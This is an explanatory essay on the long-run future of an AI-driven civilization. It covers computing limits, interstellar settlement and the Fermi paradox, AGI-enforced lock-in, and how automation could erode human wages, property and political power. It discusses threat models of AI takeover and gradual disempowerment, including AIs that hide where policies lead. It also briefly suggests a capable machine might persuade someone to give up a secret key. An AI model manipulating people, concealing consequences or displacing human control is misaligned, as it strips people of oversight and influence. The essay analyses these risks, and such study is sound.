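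A computer can achieve more with the same number of operations if it uses a better method. Sorting a billion names by comparing every pair takes $5 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons. A standard sorting method needs about $3 \times 10^{10}$, so switching to it helps about as much as adding 17 million computers. One of the ceilings Ord lists is that the best available methods may use computation badly, so that progress stops far below what physics allows.

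Some problems could not be solved even with all the Sun's power. Suppose a machine has to guess a secret key by trying every possibility, and each try erases at least one bit. Using the Sun's entire output at room temperature, it could try about $2^{181}$ keys in a year, and about $2^{214}$ in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. Many ordinary encryption systems use 256-bit keys, which have $2^{256}$ possible values. A cleverer machine would look for a flaw in the cipher or persuade somebody to hand over the key, both of which take far less energy.

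*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) suggests measuring the difficulty of a problem by the smallest product of energy and time with which any physical process could solve it. Nobody knows that minimum for inventing a drug or governing a country, so we cannot tell how capable a computer performing $10^{47}$ erasures per second would be.

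## Growth beyond the solar system and how long early arrangements could last

A civilization that already used the Sun's whole output could grow further only by doing more with the same energy or by going to other stars. Going to other stars would put it on what Baum and colleagues call an astronomical trajectory. Growth would also slow, because the supply of stars within reach can't compound the way an economy can. Agreements that people and machines have made by the time the ships leave may be hard to change later, including any on humans' share of resources.

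### Why stars cannot keep up with compound growth

Suppose settlers leave the Sun in every direction at speed $v$. After $t$ years they have reached every star within a distance $vt$. If each cubic light year holds $n$ stars, the total is

$$N = \frac{4}{3}\pi n\,(vt)^3$$

Doubling the time gives eight times as many stars, which sounds generous, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

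Faster ships reach more stars, but at any steady speed, the number of stars reached can grow by only 3% a year after 100 years of expansion and by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years.

If a civilization that already made full use of the Sun grew at 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, it would need about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ times its starting resources after a century. That is roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is some 100,000 light years across. In a century, ships travelling at the speed of light could reach only the stars within 100 light years, which number about 17,000 at the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year. Even if all of them were as bright as the Sun (most are far dimmer), the civilization would fall short by a factor of about 15 million. Slower growth only delays the shortfall. At 2% a year, it would take about 800 years for the civilization's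 needs to permanently exceed what it could reach at the speed of light.

Growth with the cube of time is an upper limit. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick, so settlers would soon run out of stars above and below them, and the total would then rise with the square of time. The next large galaxy is millions of light years away.

These limits apply to matter and energy, but a civilization could still get more out of each joule. Closing the 350,000-fold gap between present chips and the Landauer limit would allow about 49 years of growth at 30% a year. People might also keep valuing better designs that use no extra energy, and geometry doesn't limit that.

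### A planet, a swarm and six hours of sunlight

Settling distant galaxies would take billions of years, but starting might take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization not much more advanced than ours could send a probe to every galaxy it can reach. They assume that within the next few thousand years, people will learn to copy anything that occurs in nature and machines will be able to do any task that a person can do.

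The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors and collectors that beam energy back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is good enough to use. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these figures, the first square kilometre could lift enough material in five years for several hundred more. Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years, most of it in the last four, and a cloud of collectors known as a Dyson swarm would surround the Sun.

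Because of the feedback, errors in the efficiency estimate change the schedule fairly little. A process that lifted a tenth as much material with the same energy would take roughly 25 years longer. Heat is a more serious problem, and Armstrong and Sandberg raise it only for the planet's core. Lifting all of Mercury takes $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, and on their assumptions ten times that much energy arrives at the planet. If a tenth of the arriving energy ended up as heat in the ground, a surface at 1,000 K would need about 13,000 years to radiate it away. Refining the material in orbit would help, but a complete swarm within decades looks optimistic.

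The plan doesn't need a complete swarm. Its most demanding launch would use the full swarm for six hours, so a swarm a thousandth as large could power it in about eight months.

What the swarm launches is a *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from the raw materials it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including the AI that runs it, and point out that an acorn weighing one gram can build a tree that makes more acorns. Large fixed guns or lasers would accelerate each probe, at an assumed efficiency of 50%. Slowing down is harder because the probe has to carry its own fuel. For a rocket with exhaust speed $u$, the change in speed is

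$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{u}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where $m_0$ is the mass before braking and $m_1$ the mass after. The logarithm is the problem, since a little more speed or a little less exhaust speed requires far more fuel. With a fission rocket, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a probe of about 31 tonnes. If the exhaust were 20% slower, the same job would take about 1,000 tonnes.

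The launch times below assume that the full swarm does nothing else.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Launch time | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

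Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust between the galaxies as their weakest assumptions. At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe, so they send several to each target. The number needed for one to arrive is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous grains. For the longest trips at 99% of light speed they get 31 and round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent is ten times as large and $R$ rises to around 700 trillion. They say this would make it difficult to get beyond our own small group of galaxies, but that seems to apply mainly to the fastest probes. The slower ones need fewer than two per galaxy on the original estimate, so they would need at most about 1,000.

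Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams and still works after a billion years in transit. This makes the last column of the table important, because it uses the mass of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. With that mass, the launch takes up to 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale. The six-hour figure in the title is therefore doubtful, but the broader claim that intergalactic settlement would take relatively few of the resources of a civilization with a Dyson swarm holds even under much more pessimistic assumptions.

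None of the probes carries a living person, but Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that human minds could travel as data. If a brain's connections fit into 100 terabytes, a gram of diamond that stored bits as two kinds of carbon atom could store about 60 million minds.

### How far anyone can go

The expansion of the universe sets a final limit. The space between galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so a signal that leaves today will never catch up with the most distant ones. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the limit as the distance light can cover from now on, measured between galaxies as they are spaced today:

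$$r = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the scale of space compared with the present. Ord expects $a$ to eventually double every 12 billion years, which keeps the integral finite, at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that radius, fewer than 5% of those we can now observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already passed beyond it.

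The distance a ship can reach is proportional to its speed, and the volume within reach is proportional to the cube of that distance, so a top speed of 10% of light speed gives access to only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. A coasting ship gets less far, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would get about 4 billion light years from here, half as far as they could if they kept up their speed.

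These distances make the mismatch with economic growth even more extreme. Ord puts the power of all the starlight in the reachable region at $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts, which is $10^{20}$ times the Sun's output. Growth of 30% a year would require all of it within 176 years. Settlers travelling at light speed would need 60 billion years to reach 90% of the galaxies.

Each year of delay in expanding beyond the solar system puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, only one part in 5 billion of the reachable total.

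| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | nearly everything outside our local group of 55 galaxies |

Baum and colleagues' example of a civilization that keeps doubling until the galaxies recede beyond reach exaggerates the loss from delay, because a civilization limited by travel time does not double at regular intervals. Ord argues that a delay of a million years would be worthwhile if it improved the quality of what people did in each galaxy by even 0.02 percent.

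After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be permanently cut off from all the others. Ord's figures assume the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, which he says is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, the outer limit could disappear, but the cube law for new stars would still hold.

### What an empty sky implies

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that settling the Milky Way would take 1 to 100 million years, far less than the age of the galaxy's disc, which is about 10 billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by including other galaxies, since probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million of them.

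One common reply is that advanced aliens don't want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg object that every faction of every civilization would have to share this reluctance, or be controlled by others who did. A single group of enthusiasts or refugees could launch the probes. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests instead that intelligent species may be unable to sustain exponential growth. That could explain why nobody gets as far as building swarms. But a civilization that got that far would need only a brief surplus of energy to start, and its settlements could not spread exponentially anyway.

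The Fermi paradox may rest on a mistake about averages. Suppose the chance that a given star produces a technological civilization is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a million billion. Averaging the two gives an expected 125 or so civilizations among the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. Yet if the lower figure is right, which is as likely as not, the galaxy almost certainly has no civilization besides ours. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to the actual uncertainties about life and intelligence, and finds that our being alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, was never very unlikely.

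They also conclude that the silence gives no reason for pessimism about human survival. Even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, many would survive if there were many to begin with, so a high failure rate would not explain the silence. Machines that killed their makers would be a particularly poor explanation, since the machines could then expand. This removes one argument for doom but doesn't show that AI or anything else is safe.

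Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, think expanding civilizations may exist but have not reached us yet. They call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Their evidence is how early we appeared. If intelligent life must pass through several very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them grows as a power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear much later than ours. Loud aliens would explain why we are early, because other civilizations could only appear before loud ones filled the universe.

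In that case we would probably not see them yet. Ignoring cosmic expansion, we could see a civilization spreading toward us at 90% of light speed only during the last tenth of its journey here. The inference is clever but indirect, because it relies on one fact about one species and assumes that long-lived planets around small stars would otherwise be good homes for intelligence.

An expanding civilization need not even make visible changes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence is evidence against civilizations that use the power of a whole galaxy, but cannot rule out machines that spread while using little power. Armstrong and Sandberg think that settling the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. The best-supported conclusion is therefore only that few or no conspicuous galaxy-wide civilizations are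 close enough for us to have seen them.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that almost any plausible detection of another expanding civilization would mean a future border with it that limits our own expansion. Without such a detection, we can't tell whether our descendants would have billions of galaxies to themselves.

### How an arrangement might last

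If they did, the rules they started with might matter for a very long time. One reason to doubt this is that most past rulers' choices eventually lost their effect. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Will MacAskill argues that arrangements have changed so often for reasons that technology could remove: rulers die, they cannot choose what their successors value, and no institution reliably pursues its founders' goals.

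MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make extremely stable institutions possible. They define lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out. A society could therefore keep changing and still be locked in to a narrow range of outcomes.

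As MacAskill describes it, a dominant power would first train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. It would then give that AGI authority over the police and the military, most of which would also be machines. It would store copies of the original AGI in many places and reload them from time to time to check that the working versions had not changed as they learned. Two rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

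Keeping the stored copies intact is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability $p$ of corruption in a year, and once a year a machine compares $m$ copies and restores the majority version. For odd $m$ and small $p$, the chance that the majority is wrong is about

$$\binom{m}{k}p^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{m+1}{2}$$

With nine copies and a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the error rate is about $10^{-28}$ per bit per year. At that rate, 100 terabytes could last a billion years with only a one-in-10,000 chance of a single wrong bit. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Copying gives no protection against sabotage, a war that destroys every copy, or a flaw that was present from the start.

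The enforcers' chance of staying in power is much harder to estimate. If a regime has a constant probability $h$ of losing control each year, its chance of lasting $T$ years is $e^{-hT}$. With an annual risk of one in a million, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million years and practically no chance of surviving a billion. Lock-in on cosmic timescales therefore requires the risk to become far smaller than this or to keep falling.

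MacAskill explains how a regime's yearly risk of failing might keep falling. A regime that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 5% chance of failing in each period, it has about a one-in-five chance of surviving 30 periods, which together cover more than 10 billion years. If the risk were instead 5% every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be under 1%. The argument depends on whether the regime can keep finding ways to double its security. MacAskill gives some reasons to think it could. Inventions would stop upsetting the order once a civilization had discovered nearly everything, and rulers could design citizens who approved of them.

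Space settlement could make the distribution of resources permanent even without a constitution. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill considers several ways of handing out stars, including first come, first served and an auction, and notes that these two would favour whoever was most powerful or richest at the time.

The geometry of expansion strengthens his point. When two economies grow at 30% and 29% a year, the faster one pulls ahead by a factor of 2 in a century and more than 2,000 in a millennium. But if two groups settle equal slices of the sky, one at 90% of light speed and the other at 80%, the faster group ends up with a stable lead of about 1.4 times as much. Settled volume grows with the cube of time, which roughly preserves a small share that compound growth can reduce to almost nothing. The human share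 is therefore in most danger before the ships leave, while growth is still compounding. Even one percent of the reachable galaxies would be about 200 million.

### What could undo it

MacAskill says he is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. Others who find the idea important also call the case incomplete. *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as a weak point in Cold Takes' own argument that this century may be decisive, and calls the blog's earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

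Perfect copying doesn't stop a rule's meaning from drifting. If a rule reserved resources for humans, the stored AGI would have to decide whether it covered emulations, people with redesigned genes and descendants who had been changing for a million years. The AGI would know what its makers meant by "human" in ordinary cases, but they may never have had a view about these cases. Its decision would be a new choice, and could depend on small differences in its original training.

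The number of steps between the founders and their colonies also matters. Hanson has argued that settlers who hop from star to star will evolve towards rapid expansion with no concern for what they leave behind, because those who expand fastest reach each new place first. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their probes go straight to each galaxy, so at most two rounds of settlement separate any colony from its origin, which leaves little room for such selection. This is a good answer for selection during the journey, but after arrival a colony might last for billions of years, with any number of generations of minds.

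Competition threatens lock-in wherever no single power is in charge. A group that devotes resources to enforcing old rules may lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill's case for stable borders assumes that defence will beat attack, and he acknowledges that past periods of defensive advantage were temporary. The technology of settlement gives reason to doubt that assumption. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would carry about $9 \times 10^{20}$ joules at launch, as much energy as 200,000 one-megaton bombs, and a swarm of collectors could fire more than a billion of them in six hours. Planets would be easy targets. A dispersed swarm might absorb such an attack, and nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

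Distance makes central control impossible, since a message sent across the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years to get a reply. A probe beyond half of Ord's limiting radius could never report back to Earth. Each colony would need its own enforcers, and a failure rate of one in a million across 20 billion galaxies would still leave 20,000 outside the rules. Those failures would stay local if colonies could defend themselves, but otherwise the most aggressive of the 20,000 might spread. Ord expects civilizations to try to set their outposts on a good course before losing contact. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggests that people might want to settle some rules for all their descendants while everyone still lives in one place.

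Later minds may also want to revise what they inherit, and they may be smarter than the machines that guard it. A regime could ban the creation of such minds, but it would then fall behind any rival that allowed them. A single world power would have no rivals, which is one reason MacAskill treats concentrated power as a major route to lock-in. Such a power could also choose to keep the future open, for example by writing a constitution that protects some basic claims and lets later generations amend the rest. Even that would require an AGI that reliably keeps the goals its makers intended. If they specified those goals slightly wrong, even perfect copies would preserve the mistake.

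## What people would earn, own and decide if machines did most of the work

Rules that reserve resources for humans are unlikely to come about unless humans still have some influence when the rules are written. Most people's influence today comes from the wages they earn from employers who need their work, the property that the law protects for them, and the political power they have because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and voters. AI that could do nearly any job would weaken all three, though not equally or at the same speed.

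### Why the cost of computing would cap pay

An employer has little reason to pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the far future around this limit. He assumes that machines with enough computing will be able to do every kind of valuable work, and that the supply of computing will keep growing. In the long run a worker's real wage $w$ then satisfies

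$$w \le A\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the computing needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do, and $A$ is the output that a unit of computing could produce elsewhere. Someone who does the work frees $\alpha$ units of computing for other uses, and in a competitive market that is the most an employer will pay for.

Suppose an hour of someone's work takes $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and $10^{18}$ operations cost \$1. The cap on the wage is then \$3.60 an hour. If hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, the cap drops to about 6 cents after ten years. If better algorithms also cut the number of operations to a third each year, the cap reaches 6 cents in less than three years. These prices and quantities are invented. Nobody knows how many operations would replace an hour of nursing, and there is no cap while machines can't do the job.

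Whether anyone could live on 6 cents an hour depends on what else has become cheaper. If the price of goods falls as fast as the price of computing, 6 cents buys as much as \$3.60 did. In Restrepo's model, computing gets cheaper relative to other goods only during the transition, and then its price settles at $A$ and wages level off too. But people also need land to live on and to grow food. If a room still cost \$10 a day, eight hours' work at \$3.60 an hour would easily cover it, while eight hours at 6 cents would bring in about 50 cents.

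Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is fairly optimistic about total pay. He argues that workers as a group could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. An efficient market puts workers to their best use, he reasons, so their total wages in an economy with AGI must be at least as high as what they could produce in the zone. Individual workers could still lose. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete with machines for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, but that seems a lot to rely on. A zone for billions of people would need a great deal of farmland, and the owners of solar farms might outbid them for it.

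Even if wages held up, they would become a tiny part of the economy. In the model, labour's share of income can't exceed human brains' share of the combined computing capacity of brains and machines, so it would drop below 1% once machines could do about 100 times as much computing as all human brains. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations per second. Eight billion brains, at Sharma's estimate of $10^{16}$ each, would total $8 \times 10^{25}$. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would take about 23 years to reach 100 times that total.

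Machines might never take over some jobs. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but it may not be worth using computing on the rest. Fortune (2026) reported this as good news of a sort, since most human work may not be important enough to automate. But people who keep these jobs earn less than the cap, because they keep them by working for less than the computing would cost.

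### Wages could rise before they fell

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look at what happens on the way there. They break work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the ranking. People and machines are interchangeable in the tasks that machines can do, but the economy needs every task, so cheap automated work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Labour stays scarce as long as

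$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $\Phi$ the share of tasks that machines can do. When $\Phi$ gets too high for this to hold, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully absorb. Some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

The table applies the model to an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour and a moderate need to combine different tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Capital stays fixed throughout.

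| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple, then lose nearly four fifths of their value while there are still tasks that only people can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also argues that fast automation can lower wages even if machines never learn everything.

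More capital pushes wages back up, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh first suppose that some harder tasks always remain for people. With their simulation parameters, wages grow by 2% a year if the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1% a year. Wages grow by 18% if the share shrinks by 9%, which is the best pace for workers, but by only 6% if it shrinks by 15%. If the share shrinks by more than 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. These figures show how the speed of automation can determine whether it helps or ruins workers, but they shouldn't be taken as forecasts because they come from an economy with very productive capital.

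If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can get, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In the scenario where machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages also collapse early but begin to recover around year nine as investment catches up.

Limited land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the scenario where there are always tasks left for humans. AI that speeds up research has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of everything, including the labour of people who compete with machines. The model doesn't combine the two effects, so it doesn't show which would be larger.

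Wages would peak at different times for different workers. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, pay changes gradually as people move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, an occupation can suddenly lose its wage premium, while workers who can do what machines still can't earn more than ever. Korinek and Suh likewise describe a shrinking group of superstars whose wages keep rising as everyone else's fall.

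### What trade guarantees

People sometimes reply that humans will always have work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle, associated with the economist David Ricardo, that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to cook.

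That guarantees some useful work, but not a living. The person's hour of cooking saves a hundredth of an hour of machine time. If machine time costs \$5 an hour, the hour of cooking is worth 5 cents, and insuring the kitchen against human error might cost more. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the hope that a superintelligence would trade with humans much as people might trade with ants, and suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of that idea.

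People would not keep whole essential occupations to themselves either, because any bottleneck they caused would give owners a strong reason to automate that work. Restrepo notes that even in Ricardo's example, only one of the two countries has to specialize. A large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their prices.

A better hope is work that customers want *because* a human does it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even after machines could technically do everything. Restrepo is sceptical. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless artificial one that knows them perfectly, and thinks enough computing could make up for any missing human touch. He may be right about therapy and medicine, but his argument is less convincing for sport, since people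 still follow human chess decades after computers overtook the best players. If owners of capital spent a fifth of their money on things only humans could provide, labour would keep roughly a fifth of income however cheap computing became, but those wages would depend on the owners' tastes.

Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh calculate what happens if a planner slows automation to whatever pace makes wages grow fastest. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all its potential output. At that point it would be far cheaper to let machines do the work and send everyone regular payments, provided the payments continued.

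### The labour market so far

There are some signs that AI is affecting employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. But most of the decline in that share came before companies had language models, so much of it must have other causes.

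Neither figure is much evidence about the long run. A gap in young people's employment could be the beginning of general displacement or an adjustment in a few occupations. Healthy wages would not be reassuring either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise to a peak before they fall. It would help to know how hard the remaining tasks are for machines and whether they will ever run out, but payroll data can't show that until very late.

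### Living on property

People could lose their wages and still be rich if they owned the machines, but most people own very little. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the poorest half of humanity receives about 8% of the world's income and owns about 2% of its wealth. Suppose all income went to owners in proportion to what they own now. If world output rose tenfold, the poorest half would still have, on average, two and a half times its present income. If output only doubled, its income would halve. In both cases, the many people who own nothing would receive nothing. The split could also be more unequal, because the gains would go mainly to people who own computing, and people whose wealth is a house might not share in them.

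Redistribution would cost little compared with the gains. If output rose tenfold, a 20% tax shared equally would give every person twice today's average income. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A world without wages could produce enough to support everyone comfortably, but it is unclear why the people in charge would keep redistributing income.

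Owners can also become relatively poorer even if nobody takes their property. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a fully automated economy grows at 18% a year. A family that spends all its investment income keeps its standard of living, but its share of the world's wealth halves about every four years, falling to about 1/750 of its original level after 40 years. The family might not mind as long as food and machinery stay cheap, but it would if it rented its home, because when land is scarce its rent rises with the size of the economy.

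Property also depends on enforcement. The courts and police who now protect shareholders' claims are people who own property themselves. If machines took over enforcement, an owner's claim would depend on the machines' instructions, or on the wishes of whoever gives them. A settlement that reached the stars might preserve such claims for a very long time, but human shareholders would have to keep their claims until then.

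### How people could lose political power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI tries to seize it. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. If AI does the work instead, organizations can neglect human interests with few consequences for themselves, and those that do may outcompete the rest.

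People influence the economy by choosing what to buy and which jobs to take. Without wages to spend or labour to withhold, they would have less influence. Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on, so beliefs that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out with them. AI that writes stories and keeps people company would weaken that check. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that taxes data centres and has automated police would need much less from its citizens. Oil states are a partial precedent, since rulers with oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say.

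These losses can reinforce one another. Suppose wages fall and voters demand a universal income. The state then has to make up for what people lost in the economy, just as it is becoming less dependent on them. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying against the tax needed to fund that income, and some on media that makes its supporters look backward. If the lobbying works, people have less money, which makes the next argument even harder to win. At present, a group that loses in one area can often recover through another, for example by voting for compensation for lost jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's influence could decline in all these areas at once.

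Disempowerment can be *relative*, where people get richer while their share of influence shrinks, or *absolute*, where they can no longer meet their own needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going and have no realistic way of getting it back. This could happen even while elections continue.

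It is unclear how much governments' good treatment of people depends on needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people care about them and expect to be old one day. This suggests that usefulness isn't the only reason governments treat people well. But pensioners live in countries where most adults work, so we haven't seen what happens when almost nobody does.

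*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If mass unemployment caused riots or a collapse in consumer spending, the next generation of AI might lack funding or political permission. An interruption could give people time to recover their influence, but it could equally give emergency powers to whoever controlled the machines.

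### Whether aligned AI would be enough

A forum reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages would disappear but questions whether humans would lose their capital. If AIs work unpaid, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, companies can copy them until wages fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. With well-aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what its users want), each person could have a truthful adviser that invests their money and warns them about policies that would take control away from them. The reply also argues that failing to hand over decisions to AI that was both more competent and better motivated than people could be a grave mistake.

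The author expects power to concentrate among a few people and finds it hard to see how everyone could lose it. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask their own AIs whether they were heading for ruin, and would be few enough to strike a deal. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. For nearly everyone outside those governments and companies, there would be little difference between a few people holding power and no one holding it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that successful alignment worsens the danger of concentrated power, because an AGI that does exactly what its owners want could let them dominate everybody else.

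*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, which shares an author with the original paper, responds to the hope for personal advisers by pointing out that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. In its example, individuals now hold 60% of the world's agency, and companies and states hold 20% each. To extend the example, suppose AI makes individuals 10 times as capable and the organizations 100 times. Individuals' share would fall to 13%, even though they would have much better tools than before. Someone who sues a large company today faces lawyers who are also human, and may outwit them. The author expects the individual to lose if they have a cheap model and the company has the most expensive one available.

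Coordination makes this harder because a company's AIs can share one plan, while the AIs of a million citizens start with different aims. The post concludes that people need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful, which is much harder to create than an app. A reader's comment proposes a partial version, in which the government gives each citizen an equally powerful AI and they debate under fixed rules in a kind of enormous parliament. That only works if the government also restrains the more powerful AIs outside this system.

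Much depends on whether collective problems become easier to solve when everyone has smarter advisers. Better advisers might find compromises that people miss and make promises easier to verify, but they might also help each side find loopholes. There's little evidence either way, and according to the post, a lack of funding forced its author's group to cut its experiments on bargaining between AIs to almost nothing.

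*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that we could mostly leave the problem until it starts to appear, because gradual changes give people time to understand them. That argument is reasonable for wages but much weaker for political power, since people would need that power to respond. The same author, trying to describe the strongest version of the threat, imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies. No one there is forced to give anything up, but people who hand more over to slightly misaligned AI keep getting ahead. They adopt beliefs that excuse what they're doing, and they prefer AIs that don't tell them where it leads.

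### Secure but permanently minor

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if machines end up in charge, they might still treat humans well within whatever resources they leave them. People make farm animals suffer because they want something from them. A superintelligence would want nothing that humans could provide, so it would not have that reason to mistreat them. Keeping humans safe would also take very little of its resources. The author thinks that training on human writing could give AIs at least a slight regard for humanity, much as most people would be reluctant to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die if they could easily save it.

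A civilization that used all of the Sun's output would give up little by leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of that output, which is like \$90 to someone with \$200 billion. One commenter replies that billionaires don't give \$90 to everyone who could use it. Another points out that the early stages are more dangerous, because a superintelligence in a hurry might find Earth's surface the most convenient place to start building. The author answers that even a stingy superintelligence could store people as data and restore them later, or restart humanity from genetic records after the living had died. Most people alive today would not call either outcome secure.

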